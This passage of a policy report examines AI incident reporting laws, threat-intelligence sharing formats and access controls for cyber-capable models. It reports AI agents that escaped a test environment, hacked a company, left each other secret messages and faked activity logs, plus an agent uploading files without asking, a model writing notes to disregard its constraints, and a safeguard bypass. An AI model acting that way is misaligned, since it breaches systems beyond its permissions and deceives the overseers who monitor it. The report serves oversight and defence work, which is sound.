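| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incidents | No | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches named separately | No | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
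| OECD common reporting framework (voluntary) | Incidents and hazards | Yes, as hazards | None | None specified |

The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest cases. Reports go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, so a company whose system fails in several countries may have to file several reports. The European Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's framework, which is essentially a common list of questions. An agreed list would let a company reuse its answers even where the deadlines differ.

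An international standard could copy another provision of California's law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's. The provision covers only US federal rules, but if other governments recognized each other's rules in a similar way, a developer could write one report instead of several.

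### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

California officials decided that the incident did not count as a critical safety incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require at least bodily injury, and a third requires a catastrophe, which can also consist of more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only when several conditions are all met.

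In July, Arnold and Llerena assessed the incident against those conditions. The model has to use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it was then unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception also has to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident has to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet because the damage was limited.

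Evidence on the first condition came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. But SB 53's 15-day reporting period, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 19 July, had ended on 3 August. As Arnold and Llerena argue, the purpose of a report is to produce such evidence, so a law shouldn't require it before a report is due.

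New York's law would have made no difference in this incident, even if it had been in force. Its shorter, 72-hour deadline would have ended on 22 July, but it uses the same definition as California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also uses that definition.

The EU's rules are broader. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI, as the provider, had to report it to the AI Office. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 24 July, counting from 19 July. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, each informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent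 hacks*. OpenAI therefore met the deadline, at least informally. Missing it would have carried little risk, because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Act is less certain to cover future cases because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, but the next escape may involve only an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the Act is sufficient for rogue AI systems. A developer would be safest to assume it should report, but its lawyers might argue that the exemption applies.

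Two other OpenAI cases show how loosely the EU reporting duty has worked so far. In the first, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German developers' wiki as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Outsiders so far cannot tell whether the report was prompt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that in the second case, known as RubyGems, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had no formal report.

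Under the OECD's definitions, the Hugging Face case probably counts as an incident, since the agents stole private code. The framework would have given OpenAI a format for describing it, but would not have required the company to do so.

### What another country would have learned

A cybersecurity agency in Nairobi, for example, would have had no right to any of these reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. It lets officials share them with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers might not learn which company's model was involved or in what month.

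The EU has a better route in Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which, as Arnold and Llerena note, allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. A government would have to negotiate such an agreement before an incident for it to be useful in the first days. The United States and China have announced their own incident channel, but it does not help Kenya.

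In practice, the agency would have relied on what the two companies chose to publish, which was a fair amount. OpenAI followed its July notice with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report on 26 August, and let METR and Redwood investigate. But the investigators' access covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had responded. A foreign regulator could not have learned from their report whether the company had ignored earlier warnings.

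Arnold and Llerena propose broader but lighter reporting duties. A short report would be due whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure, even if no one is harmed. Regulators could then demand details, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the breach went unnoticed. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models under training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would closely fit the Hugging Face case. In November, the state's advisers recommended expanded incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s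 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### A severity scale like the nuclear one

A wider duty would bring in more reports, and officials would need a quick way to rank them. Some proposals would copy the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, plus a zero for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7.

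The raters judge an event on its effects on people and the environment, on damage to radiation barriers inside the facility, and on "defence in depth", meaning how many layers of protection failed. The event receives the highest of the three ratings. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if few layers of protection were left.

That last criterion is the most useful for AI. The Hugging Face incident would get a low rating for harm, since nobody was injured, but a higher one for failed safeguards. The test environment's containment failed, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack. The US state laws are mostly based on harm alone, which is largely why they did not cover the incident.

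An AI version would need an agreed list of safeguards, worked examples for each level, and someone with the authority to assign ratings. It would also need a way to compare different harms. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to more than $1 billion in damage. If level 7 started at $1 billion, tenfold steps would put the start of level 4 at $1 million. The two thresholds imply a figure of $20 million per casualty, and other countries might well choose a different one. There is no obvious dollar value for a stolen set of model weights or a manipulated election.

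Nuclear events are easier to rate than AI incidents because radiation can be measured, and a reactor has a known location, operator and regulator. In an AI incident, the victim may be in one country and the developer in another, and for several days in July the public did not know whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A bigger gap is that INES does not rate malicious acts, so it offers no model for what to do when a criminal directs an AI system at a hospital. Unlike damage to a single reactor, a flaw in an open-weight model also exists in every copy that people have downloaded.

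Early ratings can also be misleading. Japan rated the Fukushima accident level 5 a week after the 2011 tsunami and raised it to 7 more than three weeks later. An AI scale should mark early ratings as provisional. INES is mainly meant to inform the public about how serious an event is, and nuclear operators exchange technical lessons through a separate system. AI developers would need a similar system, because engineers can't work out what to fix from a severity rating alone.

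### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. As a first step, they want developers to keep such models off all external networks until better containment exists.

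Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that, under the letter's proposal, developers would be required to tell the body about containment failures. The signatories want governments and experts to help design the body, since a letter cannot give it authority over companies. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, compares the proposal to how the aviation industry learns from accidents, and adds that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. This makes the proposal more realistic, because the United States and the EU could disagree about licensing models and still send the same form to the same registry.

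The registry's publication delay is harder to settle. The registry would have to withhold details of an unpatched flaw until the patch is released, but it could publish much of the rest fairly soon. OpenAI, for example, published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 36 days after its first public notice.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of existential risk. The signatories partly agree, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's argument is a reason not to treat every escape as a sign of catastrophe, and so a reason against high ratings on a severity scale. It is a weaker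 argument against the registry, since developers can avoid repeating an engineering failure only if they know how it happened.

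## Setting up the exchange of threat intelligence

A registry can help engineers avoid repeating a failure, but a water company under attack needs a warning within hours, in a form its security software can use. Security teams built tools for sending such warnings well before AI models could break into networks. Those tools still work for most parts of an AI-enabled attack, so an international exchange can start with them and fill fairly specific gaps.

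### How a warning travels

Suppose an AI developer discovers that a customer has used its model to break into water companies in three countries. To warn others, the developer has to collect the evidence, remove identifying details, label the rest to show who may see it, encode it in a standard format and send it. The recipients then act on the warning and report back.

At first, the developer has the attacker's prompts and a record of the commands the model ran, while each water company has only its own network logs. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition of technology companies drafted in August 2026, would have members preserve much of this evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists prompts, traces of an agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials.

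Removing identifying detail is harder with AI records than with network logs. A log has fixed columns, so software can delete the one with customer names, but prompts are free text and may include anything an attacker pasted in, such as a stolen payroll file. Removing too much also makes the evidence less useful, since the exchange needs exact times to match a victim's report with a developer's. The exchange could keep the times for its own matching and leave them out of what it sends to members.

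The sender then labels the warning, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information may go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and its clients, and a stricter version excludes the clients. Green information may circulate in the wider security community, and clear information may go to anyone. The developer might label the attacker's server addresses green but its own detection method red. The labels have no legal force, and they work mainly because members stop trusting anyone who ignores them. An exchange for AI threats would also need a rule on whether a recipient may paste an amber report into an AI model that another company runs.

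Encoding lets recipients' software read the warning. If the attacker used a known software flaw, the warning can include its CVE identifier, so that everyone looks for the same flaw. It can also include the flaw's severity score, which helps recipients decide what to patch first. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that the score is higher for flaws that are easy to exploit, require no privileged access and have serious consequences. But the score normally rates one flaw at a time, and recent AI models can chain several moderate flaws to take over a system.

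MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the CVE catalogue with federal money, so an international exchange that relied on the catalogue would depend on a budget that one government controls. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports warnings from security experts that AI-driven threats, outdated infrastructure and funding disputes could fracture the catalogue.

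MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as stealing credentials, and the techniques that serve each one. Each technique has a number, so a water company that receives "T1003" can look up how attackers extract passwords from an operating system and how to detect it. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, judged that ATLAS did not cover harmful content or attacks that involve several agents and their tools. Cisco was introducing its own framework, which it credited with full coverage in every category. MITRE keeps updating ATLAS, so some of these gaps may be smaller now.

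The usual format for the whole message is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). It has standard records for attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and other things, and for the links between them, so software can read that a certain group uses a certain program to exploit a certain flaw. STIX 2.1 has no dedicated record for an AI model or agent. Members can add one as an extension, but they would all have to use the same extension.

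TAXII, a companion protocol, handles delivery. A water company's software can use it to check the exchange's server for new records every few minutes. Automatic delivery has become more important now that AI can turn a published patch into a working exploit in less than an hour. A warning sent by email may be too late if no one opens it until the next morning.

The recipient can then block the attacker's addresses, search its logs for the same activity and install any patch. It can also send back a "sighting", a STIX record that it has seen the same activity. Without this feedback, the exchange can't tell useful warnings from useless ones, and the developer may not learn that a banned customer has moved to a rival's model. Recipients have little reason to report back, so an exchange might make it a condition of membership.

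### An autonomous attack can look ordinary

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides the best evidence on how well ATT&CK describes AI-enabled attacks. Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the attackers' methods and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

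The ATT&CK catalogue covered every action, but not the way the most dangerous attackers combined them. It has no number for an AI system that runs a whole attack, choosing each next step as it goes and carrying it out without a person.

This gap matters in the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source tools for testing network security and letting the agent carry out much of the attack. Guru and colleagues gave the group 100 out of 100 on their risk scale, against an average of 46.8. But the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. A water company that received only a list of technique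 numbers would have had little reason to treat this attacker as exceptional.

Across all the accounts, the number of techniques explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (a correlation of 0.27). The attacker's use of the model was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

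The study covers only Anthropic's customers, and only the accounts the company knew enough about to classify. Anthropic designed the risk score, which measures how concerning a case of misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Other developers could check the results by scoring their own banned accounts in the same way. But the gap in the catalogue doesn't depend on the score, because anyone can see that the numbers are missing.

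Guru and colleagues propose new ATT&CK categories that would apply across techniques, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. An exchange could start sooner by asking on its own form how much of the attack ran without a person, what software connected the model to its tools, and how quickly the attack moved from one step to the next. Recipients could act on the answers. For example, a company that expects an attacker to cross its network in minutes might let software isolate an infected computer without waiting for a person's approval.

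### Misbehaviour without a patch

The usual tools for sharing threat intelligence may have nothing to record when a model acts outside its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes an agent that uploaded files to the internet to get a citation, without asking the user. In another case, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. Neither case involved a software flaw that could receive a CVE number. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that agents' failures are often behavioural and vary from run to run, so there may be no patch to install and no signature (the fixed pattern that security software looks for).

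Members can still share the conditions in which the failure occurred, such as the exact model version, task, tools and permissions. They can also share a test that others can run on their own systems. The exchange could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended configurations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). A recipient might then remove an agent's permission to upload files, which would prevent the harm even if the model's tendency remained.

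A test for variable behaviour needs many runs. If a recipient runs it 200 times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs an agent 10,000 times a day would see about 150 failures daily. The exchange should therefore report both the number of failures and the number of runs, because a recipient who could not reproduce a failure may have run the test only ten times.

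Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. An agent that probes a boundary and fails does no damage, so the company running it rarely tells others about the attempt. Another company running a similar agent with weaker boundaries would benefit from knowing.

An attack on one AI system is likely to work on others, so a researcher who finds one may want to warn a dozen developers. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, warning them all could take a day or more of filling in forms, because organisations ask for different information and categorise harms differently. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report that borrows elements from software security and fills in some fields automatically. An exchange that accepted one such report and forwarded it to developers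 would save researchers much of that time.

### Why firms find and disclose too little

Better forms don't help if nobody has a reason to fill them in. Whoever finds a flaw in shared software pays for the work, but others get most of the benefit. An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can be.

Suppose 100 firms use the same software, which contains an undiscovered flaw. Each firm faces a 1% chance that attackers will use the flaw to cause it a $1 million loss, so its expected loss is $10,000. Finding the flaw would cost $50,000 in computing and staff time. No single firm would spend that much to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, but the 100 firms together would avoid $1 million in expected losses, 20 times the cost of the search.

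Now suppose one firm finds the flaw by luck and protects its own systems. Disclosing it properly would cost another $15,000 in staff time and legal advice. The other 99 firms would gain $990,000, but the finder would gain nothing and might keep quiet. Legal protection and a simple reporting form would reduce the cost of disclosure, and a subsidy or shared fund could cover the search.

A club could also solve the problem even if some firms didn't join. If seven firms split the full $65,000 and the other 93 paid nothing, each of the seven would pay about $9,300 to avoid a $10,000 loss. But each would still prefer to be one of the 93, so such clubs usually need rules or a few large members with more to lose.

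With a higher expected loss of $80,000, each firm would have reason to search alone, and together they could spend $5 million finding the same flaw 100 times. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing house for vulnerabilities, is intended partly to reduce such duplicate scanning, according to the White House (2026).

The example assumes that everyone can install the patch in time. If 20 of the other 99 firms cannot, and publication raises their chance of an attack from 1% to 5%, their expected losses rise by $800,000 in total. The 79 faster firms save $790,000, so disclosure does slightly more harm than good. An exchange that pays for discovery therefore also has to help slower organisations install patches, or warn them early.

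For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. The leaders ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are the opinion of a small group, and nobody has yet measured how many attacks an AI threat exchange prevents.

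### Six designs

The table compares the main existing and proposed exchanges. They differ most in what members share, which largely determines who can join.

| Design | Members | Content | Government role | Foreign participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft, August 2026) | AI developers and users, cloud and tool providers, researchers, infrastructure operators | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents | Observer without control | Yes, after vetting |
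| Gold Eagle (running since July 2026) | US agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source groups | Software vulnerabilities and fixes | Runs it | No announced route |
| AI-ISAC (US plan, July 2025) | US critical infrastructure sectors | Threats to AI security | Would lead it | None planned |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (proposal, July 2026) | US agencies and frontier developers | Classified intelligence, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats first | Would run it in partnership with companies | Unlikely, because staff need US security clearances |
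| Frontier Model Forum (founded 2023) | Large AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None in its governance | Possible, but all its founders are American |
| Five Eyes agencies (long established) | Intelligence and cyber agencies of the United States, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Classified intelligence, plus public advice | Run it | Only the five states |

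SAFE fits the Hugging Face incident best. Under the draft, members would have to report any AI system that accesses a third party's system without authorisation, and "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible exposure of data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. If the reporting period began when OpenAI noticed the attack on Sunday 19 July, its confidential report would have been due on 23 July, a day before the deadline in the EU's Code of Practice.

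OpenAI would have had no such duty, however, because it does not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE. Anthropic, Google and Meta do not belong to it either, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Nvidia founded the alliance in July 2026, days after the incident, and later handed it to the Linux Foundation so that no single vendor would steer it. The members include Microsoft, the European companies Mistral and UiPath, and Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE.

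Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, answered doubts about the alliance by pointing to its more than 100 members and hundreds of applicants waiting to join. But the number of members is weak evidence of how much they will disclose to rivals. Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate over new AI laws, so members may have joined for political reasons. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments. The draft is useful to anyone designing an exchange, but it is not yet evidence that such an exchange works.

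Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, is already receiving reports. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and it began on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Private companies and researchers scan important software with AI models, and the government coordinates the scanning, the repairs and the delivery of patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* reports that it is believed to use VINCE, an existing reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Using a platform that coordinators already know would explain how it started within six weeks.

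Gold Eagle coordinates but can't order a company to fix a flaw. At its launch, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). This is a serious omission because Gold Eagle collects information about unpatched flaws. Experts interviewed a month later for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful because almost 20 critical flaws are published a day. A foreign bank may not have access, since McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that it was unclear whether even US organisations outside government and critical infrastructure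 could use the programme.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat intelligence. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to serve all critical infrastructure sectors. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also recommend an AI-ISAC, but mainly to connect frontier developers with national security agencies. They are most concerned that a foreign state might secretly tamper with a model, such as by planting malicious text in its training data. Hospitals and AI developers need different warnings, so whoever sets up the centre will have to choose between these versions or run two channels.

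The fusion centre would handle the most secret material. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that companies need intelligence about who is seeking dangerous capabilities, while agencies need reports of suspicious behaviour inside the models. The centre would let people with security clearances on both sides share secrets with each other. Hersman wants it to prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because cyber defenders already have channels, while biological defenders have no established channel with the AI industry.

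Trust may be the main obstacle. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a safeguard bypass that the company considered narrow, and access returned only on 30 June. Hersman sees the episode as a reason to build a standing channel. A developer might instead respond by telling the government less, unless the centre's rules limit what agencies can do with a report.

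The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem because it is an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. It includes developers that SAFE lacks, but a water company can't join, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members exchange. The Five Eyes agencies have the deepest intelligence but the narrowest membership. They do publish some advice for everyone, such as a statement on 22 June 2026 that urged leaders to patch faster and expose fewer systems to attack. Such general advice doesn't identify an attacker, and states sometimes have reasons to keep flaws secret.

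No single design covers software flaws, model misbehaviour and secret intelligence, and a body that handled all three would probably have to apply the strictest admission rules to everything. Separate channels with common formats look more practical. A flaw reported to Gold Eagle and an incident reported to SAFE could then carry the same case number, even if few people were allowed to see both files.

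### Legal barriers and their remedies

Companies often hesitate to share because of competition law, liability and privacy. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all three. Classification also limits what governments can share.

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and regular meetings between the largest AI developers could look like collusion. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption probably covers sharing an attacker's server addresses. It is less likely to cover a warning that a new model can help design a pathogen, and an agreement to delay the model's release would be riskier still. An exchange can reduce the risk by keeping prices, customers and release dates out of its reports and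 by having its own staff pass information between members. It would also need assurances from competition authorities in other countries, since the US exemption does not bind them.

The act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information. This protection does not cover the event they report, so it would not have shielded OpenAI from California's lawsuit over the security of its tests. SAFE has no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the developers with the most to disclose are outside the alliance. One possible remedy is to bar regulators from using a report as evidence but let them investigate the event independently. Stanford CRFM proposes a separate safe harbour for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, because developers' terms of use may forbid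 the methods these researchers need.

The act poses another problem for an international exchange because its definitions of the parties it protects exclude foreign governments. A US developer might be protected if it warned a bank in Nairobi directly, but it could not count on protection if it warned Kenya's cybersecurity agency. Congress could extend the protection to named foreign agencies, perhaps those that accept the exchange's confidentiality rules.

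Congress first has to keep the act in force. It has lapsed twice since September 2025, and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. A defence bill the House has passed would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech. Industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that Gold Eagle depends on the act's protections. If the act is extended only a few months at a time, a company deciding whether to connect its systems to a permanent exchange can't plan far ahead.

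The act requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. EU law is stricter in some respects. It can treat an IP address as personal data, and sending such data outside the EU needs a further legal basis, although the law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process it. For most warnings, members can avoid the problem by sharing a description of the attack and withholding the raw prompts. Investigators who need the prompts could request them case by case under a standard agreement.

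Hersman proposes giving company staff security clearances and secure systems so that they can receive classified intelligence. This suits a few large developers, but not thousands of water companies, and one country's clearance is not automatically valid in another. The House bill would require the government to be able to share threat information in real time, but only within the rules on classified information, so secret material could still arrive slowly. Agencies can instead write a short unclassified version of a report at the same time as the secret one. It can list the addresses a water company needs to block and leave out how a spy agency found them, which the company seldom needs to know.

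## Deciding who gets early warnings and defensive models

An exchange with sound formats and legal protection still has to decide whom to admit and in what order. Between April and July 2026, two AI companies and the US government decided several times who would get access to the most capable cyber models and in what order, and most governments had no say.

### Access to Mythos, April to July 2026

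When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, whose partners use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Most of the first partners were American, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

Organisations elsewhere waited different lengths of time for access. On 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK said that British banks would get the model within about a week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). Euro-area banks faced a longer wait. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) reports that the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic over access a few days before the European Central Bank (ECB) summoned these banks, in the week of 25 May, to discuss the risks from Mythos.

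On 2 June Anthropic offered about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model. They come from more than 15 countries and work in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the total at about 200. Of the 14 new countries that Crisanto and colleagues name, seven are among the EU's 27 members, none is in Africa or Latin America, and only India is a developing economy. However, Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries.

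A week later the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all users.

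The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. If so, the order denied foreign users an ability that attackers already had. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter to Anthropic, so outsiders have mainly the company's account.

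American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The government approved access for about 100 of them on 26 June, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could get access to Mythos 5.

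### Sovereign access risk

Sovereign access risk is the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts an organisation off from an AI model it relies on. The June order was a clear case, and it could happen again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments include reporting malicious activity to the US government. Some European lawmakers called this power to reimpose controls a "kill switch". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

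The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raises the possibility in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that other governments will extend the controls by permanently classifying such models as dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. They could then restrict exports even to academic researchers. The ESRB also warns that a government could use access to the models to put pressure on the EU.

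A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its patching routine would have lost access to it for almost three weeks. It could have switched to an older Anthropic model, because the US order covered only two models. Under a wider order, it would need a supplier in another country or an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Either substitute may be weaker, as the open-weight Kimi K3 was in the UK–US tests, but it would still be more useful than a model the hospital can't access. Organisations can also test a substitute before they need it.

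### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI chose to admit many more users and verify their identities. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started on 5 February. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Verified users meet fewer refusals when doing authorised defensive work, but safeguards against harmful use remain. The programme has covered GPT-5.5 since 7 May.

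This suits a small organisation better than Glasswing does, since a security engineer can apply without being responsible for widely used software. The difference is smaller at the highest levels of access. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive version at the time, for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, and it told the government who they were.

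Identity checks may make sovereign access risk worse for foreigners. In June, Anthropic had to cut off its American customers along with foreign ones because it could not tell them apart, which presumably gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. A company that records its users' nationality could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners, so the order might last longer.

### What a 56-day wait costs

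Defenders with access to a restricted model have a head start until attackers can freely use an equally good one. OpenAI calls this the "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The window probably closes by the time open-weight models catch up, because nobody can refuse service to an attacker who has downloaded the model.

UK AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber ability. The newest estimate is six to seven months, which the research group Epoch AI published on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The partners who joined Glasswing on 2 June had waited 56 days. If open-weight models take six to seven months (about 183 to 213 days) to catch up, those partners lost between 26% and 31% of their head start. With a four-month lag, they would have lost 46%.

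| Who | Days after 7 April | Loss if the lag is 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks, if they had access by 23 April | 16 | 13% | 9% | 8% |
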